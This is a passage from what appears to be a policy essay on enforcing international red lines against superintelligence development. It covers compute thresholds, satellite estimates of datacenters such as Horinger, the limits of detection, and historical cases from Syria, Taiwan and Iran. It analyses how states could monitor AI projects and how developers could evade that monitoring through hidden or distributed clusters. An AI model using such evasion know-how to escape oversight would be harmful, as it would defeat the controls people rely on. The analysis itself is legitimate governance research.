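| 81,000 (Horinger) | 11 hours | 5 days | 48 days | 1.3 years |
| 100,000 | 9 hours | 4 days | 39 days | 1.1 years |
| 1,130,000 (Colossus 2) | 49 minutes | 8 hours | 3.4 days | 34 days |

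The first row shows why MIRI chose 16 chips. A small group with an undeclared cluster would need years to reach the banned level. Scher and colleagues assume that the chips use a faster, less precise kind of arithmetic and run at 50% of full speed, which shortens the time from 6.6 years to two.

The short times in the lower rows make it hard to use the training run itself as the trigger for sabotage. Colossus 2 could pass MIRI's limit before a cabinet could meet, and even a run of 10^26 FLOP would take it only days.

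A datacenter takes much longer to build. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), a dated record of satellite observations of the site, shows that buildings there took about two years on average to go from the start of the shell to operation at nearly full capacity. A government that made the concentration of chips its trigger could therefore have warning from the time the walls went up. This is the best argument for the hardware line, since lines around automated research and capability jumps cannot give as much warning.

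### What outsiders can see

AI chips use a lot of electricity and turn nearly all of it into heat. One H100 draws 700 watts, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the draw of 100,000 of them at about 130 megawatts. Such a site needs a substation, heavy transmission lines and rows of cooling equipment, all visible in satellite images. Its owner could bury the power lines, but the digging would probably be visible too.

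Aluminum smelters and desalination plants use about as much power as large datacenters and have comparable transmission lines, so Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors visit all the smelters to check that nobody has converted one into a datacenter. A state without inspectors would have to tell smelters from datacenters by their cooling equipment, which looks different.

Satellites become unreliable for detecting datacenters below about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Smaller ones start to look like any other commercial building. Generating power on site could hide a larger datacenter. The reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, so a determined government could in principle run a big cluster off the grid.

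Supply-chain records can help find datacenters that images miss. Few companies make the chips, and datacenters need specialized parts whose suppliers keep records. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also suggests using social media posts and news reports, which can reveal a construction site, but expects these methods to struggle with a datacenter that is underwater or otherwise well hidden.

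Epoch AI has used such sources to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. It has found the buildings that house just 15% of them, though it looked only for large sites. Smuggling widens the gap, and Scher and colleagues think 100,000 to a million H100s had probably entered China illegally by late 2025.

MIRI's draft sets the boundary at 16 chips because it assumes declarations, inspectors and the help of local police. Even with that help, the draft expects the search for clusters of that size to take until the second year. Setting a red line is harder for a state acting alone, which could reliably spot only clusters of about 10,000 chips or more. A cluster of that size could pass MIRI's training limit in four days.

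Satellites can't show whether a datacenter is training a new model or answering customers' questions, because the walls, chips and cooling towers are the same. Training usually needs much faster connections between the chips, but the cables are indoors. Measurements of power and heat from outside the fence might give some clues to what the chips are doing, but Scher and colleagues think that real assurance requires cameras, monitoring devices or people inside. Outsiders also can't see which model is being trained or how efficient the training method is, and two companies could run identical datacenters for a month and produce models of very different ability.

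### Counting chips at Horinger

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) shows how much researchers at Epoch AI could learn about a data center from commercial satellite images and public documents. A national intelligence service could presumably learn more.

The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-story buildings, but the number of buildings is a poor measure of its AI capacity. Modern AI servers use more than ten times as much power as average servers in the same space, so they need much more cooling. Because the roofs in the north zone have few or no cooling towers, Cottier and Bye excluded it, which left four buildings with dense cooling.

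They estimated from the type, size and number of the cooling units that those buildings had 286 megawatts of capacity for computing equipment. Then they looked for signs that the buildings were running. One picture showed water vapor over a cooling tower, and another showed colored "ghosts" on the fans, which appear when something moves while the satellite is taking its picture. Epoch's record of the site also mentions cars parked outside one building. By August 2026 three of the four buildings seemed to be running.

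Pictures of a roof don't show which chips are inside, so Cottier and Bye inferred them from Huawei's sales, assuming that chips start work four months after sale. Epoch also assumes that servers fill about 76% of the racks, the rate reported for the surrounding district. The resulting estimate was about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s.

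Cottier and Bye give a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000 around that figure. Under the assumptions in the table above, a run of 10^26 FLOP at Horinger would take 107 days at the low end and 27 days at the high end. If China's rivals had drawn a red line at 100,000 H100-equivalents, they could not determine from the best public estimate whether Horinger had crossed it. Epoch AI expects the fourth building to open around December 22, 2026, and to bring the site to 104,000 H100-equivalents. That date is based partly on a local government notice that the building had passed its completion checks and on a guess that installing the servers would take three months.

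Horinger is also one of the better-documented Chinese sites. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, report that published estimates of China's total datacenter capacity differ by a factor of 15. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells its own count, so it has a reason to stress the flaws in others. It puts the total at over 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 for the United States at the end of 2026, but its count includes every kind of datacenter.

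Announcements can mislead more than pictures. *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) relays a report that the Chinese company Z.ai has finished a one-gigawatt site using only Chinese chips and has switched on part of it. If a full gigawatt went to chips, at Horinger's ratio of computing power to electricity, the site would have about 480,000 H100-equivalents, nearly six times Horinger's total. An analyst who believed the headline would conclude that the site was by far the largest AI cluster in China, when much of it might still be empty halls.

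### An equal line would bind the United States first

Horinger has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, the largest AI datacenter in the world. Cottier and Bye searched China's main datacenter regions and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

Suppose that Washington and Beijing agreed to limit each site to 200,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2, in the United States, would already have more than five times that amount. Horinger, in China, would be well under the limit and would still be under it in early 2028, when Epoch AI projects that the site will reach 141,000. The same limit would therefore require only the United States to shut down computing capacity.

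The imbalance will probably last a while. High-bandwidth memory limits how many AI chips Huawei can make. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of this memory as Huawei in 2026 and will still have 11 times as much in 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's own supply of usable memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

China would therefore have good reason to propose a hardware line, and the United States to suspect the offer. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would give up the American lead in AI, but they think this is worth it because they expect the race to end in catastrophe whoever is ahead. An American official who feared Chinese dominance more than a loss of control would see it as a bad trade.

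The line has a different defect as a unilateral threat. If Beijing announced tomorrow that it would sabotage any cluster of more than 200,000 chips, a rival would already have crossed the line, and Beijing would have to attack the site in Tennessee or its threat would lose credibility. It could instead set the limit above the largest American site, perhaps at five million chips, but that would permit far more than what presumably worries it now. Washington has more freedom because it could set a line above Horinger that no Chinese site has reached, but it would then be threatening to bomb China for building something a fraction of the size of what SpaceX already runs.

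Comparing single sites could also mislead, because a country might connect many medium-sized datacenters for one large training run. A red line based on the compute at each site would not cover that run.

### A threshold that goes out of date

Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better training methods cut the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need about 1.2 × 10^24 in four years and would fall below MIRI's limit a few months later.

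The same trend shrinks the data center needed to train a dangerous model. If training one took 100,000 chips today, it would take about 11,000 in two years and 3,700 in three. After a little more than two years, the cluster would be too small for satellites to find reliably. More efficient chips would make detection even harder, because they would fit more computing power into the same ten megawatts.

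Koopmanschap and Barten call the amount of computing power at which a method of control stops working its "enforcement breaking point". They compare watching the chips in known facilities, tracking newly made chips, and finding hidden ones. As the dangerous amount of computing power shrinks, the first two become more expensive but remain feasible. Finding hidden chips stops working first, and it is most of what a hostile government with no inspectors would have to do.

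Algorithms can also improve in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A similar discovery in a private laboratory could make a red line based on computing power obsolete before any foreign government learned of the discovery.

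In 2023, Yudkowsky said that the ceiling on training compute would have to come down over time. A treaty can include a procedure for lowering it. MIRI's draft treaty lets the head of its technical body lower a threshold immediately in an emergency, for 30 days, after which the United States and China would have to approve the change. A state that had set the limit by its own threat would have to announce a lower one every year and threaten people who had complied the year before.

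The draft would also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, as well as research into better AI chips. Scher and colleagues dislike this idea but see no way to avoid it. They think it is feasible because the leading companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, so investigators could interview many of them and offer asylum to whistleblowers.

This brings back much of the difficulty that a hardware line was supposed to avoid. A foreign government can photograph a cooling tower, but it would have to learn from people what they were working on, as it would with automated research. A few researchers with ordinary computers could make the discovery that matters, and the paper acknowledges that such small efforts would be hard to detect.

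### Training without a large datacenter

The case for watching datacenters assumes that frontier training needs many chips in one place. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, warn that new methods are weakening this assumption by reducing how much data the chips have to exchange. Training spread over many sites is harder to detect and shut down, and a saboteur would have to find every site and then disable enough of them.

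Rahman, who also works at MIRI, finds that a well-funded developer could exceed the draft treaty's training limit using only clusters too small to require registration, and proposes tighter registration rules to make this harder.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews skeptics' objections to governing AI compute. The most far-reaching comes from a critic named Mueller, who argues that AI computing is ordinary distributed computing, so governing it would mean controlling computer networks in general. The paper does not go that far, but it accepts that outsiders could lose the ability to see frontier training runs within a decade if distributed training keeps improving.

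Advocates can partly answer this by pointing out that a hidden network still needs chips, which only a handful of factories make. Kryś and colleagues therefore think export controls will remain useful even if datacenters become easier to hide. The largest developers also currently have strong commercial reasons to build huge sites, as Colossus 2 and Horinger show. But a red line might change that, because a company that expected an airstrike on any cluster above a certain size would have good reason to learn to work with smaller ones. The threat would then push the most worrying projects out of sight, much as Iraq moved its nuclear program into hiding after Israel bombed Osirak.

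Training compute is also a limited measure. Scher and colleagues see reasoning models, which do more of their computing when they answer, as an early sign that training may matter less than it did. Automated research done mainly by running many copies of an existing model might never involve a training run large enough to cross a threshold.

### What an early line would forbid

Most large clusters run everyday services, such as helping people with email. A red line that treated all of them as suspect would produce many false alarms if a state acted on it without other evidence. MIRI's draft would let existing AI services continue under supervision and exempts uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, but it would stop companies from training better general models, possibly for decades.

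Scher and colleagues acknowledge several drawbacks to their proposal: lost benefits from AI, harm to industry and financial markets, leaks of sensitive information through inspections, and some risk that governments would abuse their new surveillance powers. They argue that the present course carries a greater risk of abuse of power, because a handful of people could end up controlling a superintelligence.

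Their main argument for an early line is that a late one may not be enforceable. They say a government that waits for proof of danger won't get it until the model is finished, and would then have to control what people do with the model on every chip that can run it. That is far more intrusive than checking for large training runs.

Critics could accept all this and still reject the line as a reason for force. MIRI believes that superintelligence could cause human extinction, and says that even a 10% chance would justify drastic measures. Someone who thinks the risk is far lower, or that AI will improve gradually and leave nobody in control of the world, would see enforcing the line as risking a war to stop a company from training a somewhat better chatbot. The hardware line makes it easier to agree on whether a limit has been crossed, but people could still disagree about whether crossing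 it is dangerous.

With a limit of 10,000 chips, the rival would also know exactly what it had to give up to comply. Huawei would lose most of a site that Epoch AI values at $6.4 billion, and SpaceX would lose far more. Scher and colleagues considered going further by decommissioning the existing chips and the factories that make them, so that a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild before it could make a superintelligence. They decided that monitoring could work without this. They also mention kill switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters, which would make sabotage unnecessary.

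Without such an agreement, a government would have to choose its own threshold and decide whether to publish it. If it published the threshold, its rival would know how much could safely be built and could stop just below that amount. If it kept the threshold secret, the rival might cross it without knowing.

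## A stated line and an unstated one: Syria and Taiwan

In 2012 the United States publicly warned Syria's government not to use chemical weapons, and for decades it has declined to say whether it would fight for Taiwan. Both cases are more complicated than people often suggest when they cite Syria as proof that a red line is worthless unless someone enforces it, or Taiwan as proof that a vague one can hold for generations.

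### Syria: some gas or no gas

On August 20, 2012, seventeen months into Syria's civil war, a reporter asked President Obama whether he might use the military to secure the country's chemical weapons. Obama replied that a red line for him was seeing "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized", and he spoke of "enormous consequences". He did not say what the consequences would be or how much gas would count as "a whole bunch".

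By the spring of 2013, conventional weapons had killed more than 70,000 people in Syria, roughly as many as died immediately in the atomic bombing of Nagasaki, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2013). It called the line between chemical and conventional weapons arbitrary and morally questionable. But a ban on poison gas has a great strategic advantage, which Thomas Schelling, the American theorist of deterrence, described in the 1960s. "No gas" is simple, whereas "some gas", the line Obama chose, raises the questions of how much and where.

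Small gas attacks soon tested Obama's warnings of 2012. In March 2013 gas killed about two dozen people at Khan al-Assal, near Aleppo, and the government and the rebels blamed each other. World Politics Review's *Without Consensus, U.S. Red Lines Can't Force Action* describes how evidence of sarin, a nerve agent, drew attention back to those warnings. In April the White House told Congress that intelligence agencies believed, with "varying degrees of confidence", that the government had used sarin on a small scale. Obama said he still needed to know who had used it, when and how. By June his administration was confident that the Syrian government had used it. The administration estimated that chemical attacks had killed 100 to 150 people and promised the rebels military aid, but it did not attack.

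In July 2013, Guzansky wrote in *Thin Red Lines* that a red line is an attempt to define the rules of the game and so prevent escalation. By then, Syria's government could reasonably have concluded that the rules allowed small attacks.

On August 21, rockets filled with sarin hit Ghouta, a group of Damascus suburbs. The American government counted 1,429 dead, while British and French estimates were several times lower. UN inspectors had arrived in Damascus three days earlier to investigate the previous attacks, so they could collect samples quickly. They confirmed the sarin, but their mandate did not allow them to say who had fired it. The United States published its case against the Syrian government nine days after the attack.

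Britain's Parliament had voted on August 29 against joining a strike. On August 31 Obama announced that he had decided to attack but would first ask Congress, where he seemed likely to lose. On September 9 Secretary of State John Kerry told a reporter that Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, could avoid a strike by handing over all his chemical weapons within a week, but added that Assad wasn't about to do it. Russia took up the idea that day. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and by June 2014 ships had carried away the last of the roughly 1,300 tons of chemicals it had declared.

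The type of line had changed along the way. *Crossing the Red Line* (Robinson, Diehl and Pack, 2014) distinguishes deterrent lines, which forbid an act indefinitely, from compellent ones, which demand an act, usually by a deadline. Others can see more easily whether a compellent demand has succeeded. By the same logic, it would be easier to tell whether a rival had shut down a particular datacenter by a given date than whether it was obeying a standing ban on dangerous AI research.

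The deal did not end chemical warfare in Syria. The government turned to chlorine, an industrial chemical it did not have to surrender, and in April 2017 it used sarin again, killing more than 80 people at Khan Shaykhun. President Trump fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base three days later. Researchers at the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin later counted 336 chemical attacks in the war, about 90% of them after Ghouta.

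### What it costs to back down

Senator John McCain blamed Obama's foreign policy for Russia's behavior in Ukraine in 2014, and many commentators linked Russia's seizure of Crimea to Obama's handling of Syria. Scholars disagree about such claims. Daryl Press studied how leaders judged threats in several twentieth-century crises and concluded that they looked mainly at the opponent's present power and interests, and hardly at whether it had backed down before. But Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo analyzed a large number of disputes statistically and found that states that had backed down were more likely to face new challenges.

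Dan Altman, a political scientist who specializes in red lines, thinks a state fears retaliation just after it crosses a line, even if none ever comes. While that fear lasts, the other side can trade its restraint for concessions. Syria fits this pattern. Assad gave up most of his chemical weapons within a year without being struck, and the chemical attacks resumed once the danger of a strike had passed.

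A state that let an AI red line go unenforced could get less in return than Washington got from Syria. Inspectors could weigh Syria's chemical stockpile and ships could take it away, but a rival that agreed to hand over a model could keep a copy. The useful concessions would be inspections or the closure of a datacenter, and the state would have to extract them quickly. Even though people had filmed the Ghouta attack, Washington needed nine days to present its case and another two weeks to reach a deal.

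In February 2022, with Russian troops on Ukraine's border, Altman and Powers's *When Redlines Fail* described two further drawbacks of red lines. A rival can ignore the line, leaving the state that drew it to fight or look weak, and a public threat can provoke resistance. The paper also warned that punishing Russia in advance would remove its reason to comply, and proposed making sanctions as heavy as possible if it invaded and as light as possible if it did not. Washington largely held its sanctions back, and Russia invaded three weeks later, which suggests that a clear demand with a clear reward for compliance can still fail if a leader wants what the line forbids badly enough.

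### Taiwan: the unstated response

American vagueness about Taiwan goes back to the 1950s, when Mao Zedong was threatening to invade the island. An opinion piece in The Hill recommends President Eisenhower's approach for avoiding the pitfalls of red lines, arguing that he deterred Mao without drawing explicit ones. Eisenhower and Schelling both feared that governments would lock themselves into a conflict by overstating the stakes. In March 1955, officials worried about how Eisenhower would answer if reporters asked whether he would use nuclear weapons to defend Taiwan's small offshore islands. He told his press secretary, "Don't worry, Jim, if that question comes up, I'll just confuse them."

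An incomplete American line had already left some islands open to attack. In December 1954 the United States signed a treaty to defend Taiwan and the nearby Pescadores, but the treaty did not name the smaller islands along the Chinese coast. Less than seven weeks later Chinese forces captured one of them, Yijiangshan, but did not attack Taiwan.

The treaty lapsed after Washington recognized the government in Beijing in 1979. Under the Taiwan Relations Act of that year, the United States sells Taiwan defensive weapons and regards any attempt to settle its future by force, including an embargo, as a matter of "grave concern". The act does not say that American forces would fight.

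Washington has two reasons for not saying whether it would defend Taiwan. A firm promise might encourage a Taiwanese government to declare independence, which Beijing has said would mean war, and a firm refusal might encourage Beijing to invade. Critics such as Richard Haass, a former State Department official, think China has grown too strong for this approach and want an open commitment to defend Taiwan. President Biden said four times that he would defend it, and each time his aides said that the policy had not changed. In 2025 President Trump went back to refusing to answer.

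China has not invaded, which is the main evidence that ambiguity works. But Robinson and colleagues observe that the absence of an unwanted act doesn't prove the threat prevented it. For most of this period China lacked the ships to land an army, and an invasion would have risked its trade with rich countries. China has also become bolder in ways short of invasion. Since August 2022 its military aircraft have routinely crossed the median line, an informal boundary down the middle of the Taiwan Strait that both sides had mostly respected.

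Russia's nuclear threats over Ukraine offer a second test. Sinovets (2023), in *Fifty shades of red*, finds that their vague wording deters by spreading fear of nuclear war. Western governments hesitated for months over each new kind of weapon, but they sent tanks in 2023 and fighter jets in 2024, and late that year the United States let Ukraine fire American missiles deep into Russia. An opinion piece about Putin's red lines on the website Almendron argues that such lines are almost never fixed, because what states say they won't accept can change radically and quickly. Russia's threats seem to have slowed Western help and kept NATO's armies out, but they failed to stop any particular weapon for good.

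Altman argues that states often do best by being clear about the forbidden act while staying vague about the consequences. The United States does roughly this over Taiwan, where MIRI notes that the implicit line under the ambiguous policy is the start of a large-scale attack. Obama was vague about both in his 2012 warning to Syria. Data on economic sanctions threatened between 1971 and 2000 give Altman's argument some support. The threats specified the demand in 74% of cases and the consequences in only 47%, and those with specific demands succeeded more often.

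### Four ways around a line

Altman (2015), in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, studied how states get past red lines without triggering a response. Their usual method is the fait accompli, in which a state takes what it wants and the other side can reverse this only by starting a fight. In 1948 the Soviet Union closed the roads and railways into West Berlin, and the Western powers could have reopened them only by force. They flew supplies in instead, and the Soviets, who could have stopped the flights only by shooting down the planes, did not do so.

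Altman collected all the land grabs since 1918 and found that states gained territory by seizing it far more often than by threatening a rival into giving it up. Two-thirds of the grabs targeted a gray area, either an island awkwardly placed between two countries or an unclear stretch of border. That share doesn't show how much danger a gray area adds, because quarrels tend to start where borders are unclear anyway.

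South Asian Voices' *Advancing Without Attacking in India-Pakistan Conflict Dynamics* finds that Altman's account largely fails for India and Pakistan, which readily use force against each other. In 1999 Pakistani troops occupied Indian positions near Kargil, in Kashmir, without an open attack. India began fighting as soon as it discovered them, and Pakistan lost the positions.

A red line is most vulnerable, in Altman's theory, if it is arbitrary, imprecise, incomplete or unverifiable. AI gives examples of all four.

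When a red line is arbitrary, a small step past it looks much like a small step short of it. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* proposes that companies halt once a model has a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person two months, roughly how long a good researcher needs to write a paper for a leading AI conference. It calls the figure "somewhat arbitrary" but defends making a concrete commitment. A company could accept such a rule, but a government would struggle to explain why it bombed a datacenter over a model that could do nine weeks of work when seven had been acceptable.

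An imprecise red line leaves unclear what it forbids. Israel promised not to be the first to introduce nuclear weapons into the Middle East. In 1968, while negotiating to buy American jets, its ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, said that an untested and unannounced bomb did not count as introduced. If a red line forbids "fully automated AI research," a company could similarly claim to comply by keeping one engineer to approve whatever its AI proposes.

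An incomplete red line leaves open another route to the same end, such as chlorine in Syria. A limit on the chips at one site leaves a rival free to link several smaller sites. A red line is unverifiable if the other side cannot detect or prove that it was crossed. Even in Syria, where there were bodies to examine, each side could blame the other for the chemical attack at Khan al-Assal.

The table gives a rough rating of four possible AI lines against these weaknesses.

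| Possible line | Arbitrary | Imprecise | Incomplete | Unverifiable from abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully automated AI research | No | Yes | Partly, if nearly full automation is as fast | Mostly |
| A lead of more than six months | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| A training run above 10^24 FLOP | Yes | No | Yes, as methods improve | Yes |
| A site above 100,000 H100-equivalents | Yes | No | Yes, by linking sites | Partly |

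A government can make a vague red line precise by choosing a number, but the number will be arbitrary and a rival can usually find a way around it. Unlike "no gas" and "no invasion of Taiwan," no candidate red line for AI is both precise and non-arbitrary.

### Does an AI line have to be precise?

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence does not need precise lines announced in advance. They see such lines as one of several ways to shape a rival's sense of risk, along with ambiguity and continuing communication. Their main example is American generals' threat to answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on infrastructure with nuclear force. Nobody knows how destructive the attack would have to be, but no rival has taken down the American power grid. They add that courts apply vague words like "reasonable" every day, and that tax law, which avoids such words, is unusually fragile.

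They do limit how vague a line can be, calling a threshold like "AGI" vacuous. They say governments should start with a more definite but still ambiguous line, then use regular talks to clarify how they would react to particular developments. If the talks fail, "early escalations themselves act as a message that a line has been crossed."

The power grid example is weaker than it looks. A blackout is unmistakable and nobody causes one in the course of ordinary business, so the only ambiguity is how large it must be to cross the line. The threat also did not stop the preparations. In February 2024 American agencies reported that the Chinese hackers known as Volt Typhoon had kept access to some infrastructure networks for at least five years. Deterrence may well have prevented a blackout without preventing the steps that would make one possible. MAIM has to stop a project before it is finished,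 so its threats have to deter the preparations.

The comparison with law leaves out the courts. People learn what "reasonable" means because courts rule on many cases and explain their decisions. The United States and China have no such court, so they would first learn what a vague AI line meant when one of them sabotaged the other's project.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy who had criticized MAIM with Wildeford, sets out the arguments on both sides. Delaney breaks the argument for MAIM into three claims, assuming the United States is ahead: China would expect a lone American superintelligence to disempower it, China would use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months, and Washington would back down rather than risk a world war. Delaney gives these claims probabilities of about 70%, 60% and 60%, each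 assuming the ones before it, which makes about 25% for all three.

The lack of clear red lines counts against the second claim. Even self-improving AI is "quite fuzzy and continuous", and the United States could add chips and enlarge its training runs so gradually that China never saw a moment to intervene.

Delaney counters that nobody knows exactly what a Russian jet or drone would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, yet Russia would surely be more aggressive if it knew that nothing would happen. Recent history only partly supports this. Turkey shot down a Russian jet in 2015 after an incursion that lasted seconds, but when three Russian jets spent about 12 minutes in Estonian airspace in September 2025, NATO fighters intercepted them without firing. Russia tests the response but seldom pushes very far. In each incident, though, everyone could see on radar that the jets had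 crossed a border, and only the response was uncertain.

An invented example shows how salami slicing can defeat an ambiguous threat. Suppose a rival needs 20 steps to reach superintelligence and thinks there is an even chance that the threat of sabotage is a bluff. If the threat is real, the response is equally likely to come at any of the steps. The risk of taking step *k*, given that nothing has happened so far, is

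1 / (41 − k)

The risk of sabotage is 2.5% at the first step and just under 5% at the last. It grows slowly because each unpunished step makes a bluff look more likely. A government that considered the whole path in advance would see a 50% chance of sabotage and might well decide not to start, but a company deciding whether to train one more model would never see a risk above 5%. If the other state had named the tenth step as its line, that step alone would carry the full 50% risk.

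Altman's research lends some support to the defenders of ambiguity. Few states since 1918 have taken a neighbor's territory slice by slice in peacetime, which suggests that the tactic is harder than it sounds. AI companies, however, release a slightly better model every few months because customers pay for it, and they don't need a plan to evade anyone.

Delaney also agrees with Hendrycks and Khoja that escalation can show where the line is. China would probably begin with cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage, which would give both sides time to negotiate. It might need to show the line through such attacks because it has issued many "final warnings" followed by little action, and Washington could take a new one for a bluff.

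An early attack marks a line only if the victim knows who did it and why. Hendrycks and Khoja say that sabotage can deter even if nobody can attribute it, and the damage alone may do so. But a laboratory that mistakes sabotage for an ordinary fault, or blames the wrong country, learns nothing about where the line is. Even a laboratory that guessed the culprit might not know whether it had provoked the attack by buying chips, enlarging its training run or automating its research. The saboteur could explain privately, but it would have to admit to the attack.

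Beardsley and Wilkenfeld (2025), who study how crises escalate, agree that opening moves carry many signals about each side's red lines. They also find some evidence that crises are most likely to escalate near the start. A state that used sabotage to mark its red line would therefore send its first clear signal when the risk of escalation may be highest.

Wildeford and Delaney asked what level of AI development would be too much if the United States advanced gradually. A rival that would rather avoid a fight needs to know the answer. Schelling observed that a threat works only if the other side is assured that complying will keep it safe, and nobody can give that assurance about a line the rival can't locate. A cautious rival might stop far short of the line, as the advocates hope, or it might decide that sabotage is coming whatever it does and move its project underground.

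The United States had a similar difficulty with Iran. President Biden promised that Iran would never get a nuclear weapon on his watch, and his envoy warned against advances that came "too close for comfort". Brewer and Miller (2021), in *A Redline for Iran?*, argued that Washington had long been able to avoid thinking concretely about what would trigger an attack, because Iran was many months or years from having the material for a bomb. With that time down to about a month, they wanted officials to decide which advances were worth threatening force to prevent. JINSA, an American institute that favors a hard line on Iran, recommended in *Blocking the Breakout* a "firm but not overly precise" line backed by a record of using force. The warning "too close for comfort" did not specify how much enrichment was too much, and Iran went on enriching uranium to 60% until Israel and the United States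 attacked in June 2025.

Ambiguity about AI red lines likewise does little harm while the danger is distant, but it becomes harmful as a rival approaches the line. If automated research multiplied the pace of progress, the talks that Hendrycks and Khoja rely on to clarify the line might have only weeks to do so.

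## War games and the risk of misreading a rival

A state that misreads its rival can start the conflict its red line was meant to prevent. Something close to this happened in November 1983, when NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in a command exercise called Able Archer. Soviet intelligence had been looking for signs of a surprise nuclear attack for more than two years, in an operation known as RYAN. Its officers abroad had to report details like how many windows were lit in government buildings at night. According to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who was spying for Britain, they sent alarming reports that they didn't believe themselves. During the exercise, some Soviet aircraft in East Germany and Poland went on higher alert. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the American air forces in Europe, noticed and advised against matching it. Historians still disagree about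 how close the exercise came to causing a war.

*How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a closed-door simulation of a crisis between the two countries. The American team thought it was signaling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. Warships and troop movements have an obvious military purpose, but a government watching a rival's AI companies would have to decide whether an order for chips was preparation for anything.

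### Four ways to misjudge an AI project

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold thinks MAIM makes such mistakes likely. He set out four problems in an August 2025 essay for AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits.

*Spies may watch the wrong things.* The MAIM proposal focuses mostly on compute, chips and datacenters. Arnold thinks that new algorithms, new model architectures and ways of learning more from the same data could matter as much, citing DeepSeek-R1 as an example. He imagines American officials who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud computing service. They could also miss a powerful new architecture because it involved no new construction.

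*Progress may be too fast for spies to detect in time.* MAIM needs a period in which a dangerous project is visible but unfinished. Arnold cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a "fast takeoff" that lasts minutes, hours or days, which would leave no such period. This is an extreme case, but a government could worry about it without expecting it.

*There are many places to watch.* Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories that develop frontier models, some with several sites, and a few more in allied countries. He thinks China can monitor its rival more easily than the United States can, because American laboratories guard their secrets badly and Chinese companies work closely with a state that has few limits on counterintelligence. The number of sites is probably the least serious problem he raises for now, since very large training runs still need scarce hardware that only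 a few companies can afford.

*Spying can itself cause a crisis.* An agent who copies a laboratory's files to gauge its progress has also stolen its work, and the victim cannot tell which was the aim. Arnold also expects states to spread false information that makes their AI look weaker than it is. A rival that found out would wonder what they were hiding.

A government that suspects a project can attack or wait, and its suspicion can be right or wrong.

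| | The project is a real threat | The project is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack** | The project slows or stops, and the rival may retaliate | False alarm: an unprovoked attack, which may bring retaliation and escalation |
| **Wait** | Missed warning: the rival may gain lasting dominance | Nothing happens, but the suspicion remains |

Arnold expects a frightened government to worry most about missing a warning, because it may think it could survive retaliation but not a rival's permanent dominance.

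### When most alarms are false

Nobody has measured how well any warning system can spot a bid for superintelligence, so these numbers are only illustrative. Suppose an intelligence service examines 1,000 suspicious projects, 50 of which (5%) are real threats. Its warning system catches 90% of the real threats and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless projects. That produces 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so only about 32% of the alarms are real. Most alarms are false, even though the system judges 90% of projects correctly, because harmless projects are far more common than dangerous ones.

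If the system wrongly flagged only 1% of the harmless projects, it would raise 9 or 10 false alarms alongside the 45 correct ones, so about 83% of its alarms would be correct. Better knowledge of harmless projects would therefore make the alarms much more reliable, even if the service got no better at finding dangerous ones.

The result also depends on how common real threats are.

| Share of suspicious projects that are real threats | Alarms that are real, if the system wrongly flags 10% | Alarms that are real, if it wrongly flags 1% |
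|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 48% |
| 5% | 32% | 83% |
| 20% | 69% | 96% |

Intelligence services have no past superintelligence projects on which to test a warning system, so they would have to guess its error rate and the share of projects that are real threats. One competent analyst could judge an alarm 8% likely to be real and another could judge the same alarm 69% likely, depending on what they believed before it went off.

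The risk of a false alarm also grows with repeated reviews. If the service reviews 20 harmless projects four times a year and each review has a 1% error rate, it has a 55% chance of at least one false alarm that year, assuming the errors are independent.

Leaders may act on an alarm that is probably false. Let *M* be the harm from ignoring a real threat and *F* the harm from attacking a harmless project. If *p* is the chance that the threat is real, attacking looks better than waiting once *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which means once

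p > F / (F + M)

If a missed warning and a mistaken attack are equally bad, a leader should attack only when the threat is more likely than not. If a missed warning is nine times as bad, a 10% chance of a threat is enough. In the example where 32% of alarms are real, a leader who judges a missed warning a little more than twice as bad as a mistaken attack would attack on every alarm. If the leader judges it 20 times as bad, a 5% chance is enough, so the leader would attack a suspicious project without waiting for the warning system.

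Governments have reasoned this way. According to the journalist Ron Suskind, Vice President Dick Cheney argued after the September 11, 2001 attacks that if there was even a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the United States had to treat it as a certainty. By this formula, his position implies that a missed threat is at least 99 times as bad as a needless response. The most expensive false alarm of that period led to the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which could not strike back at American cities.

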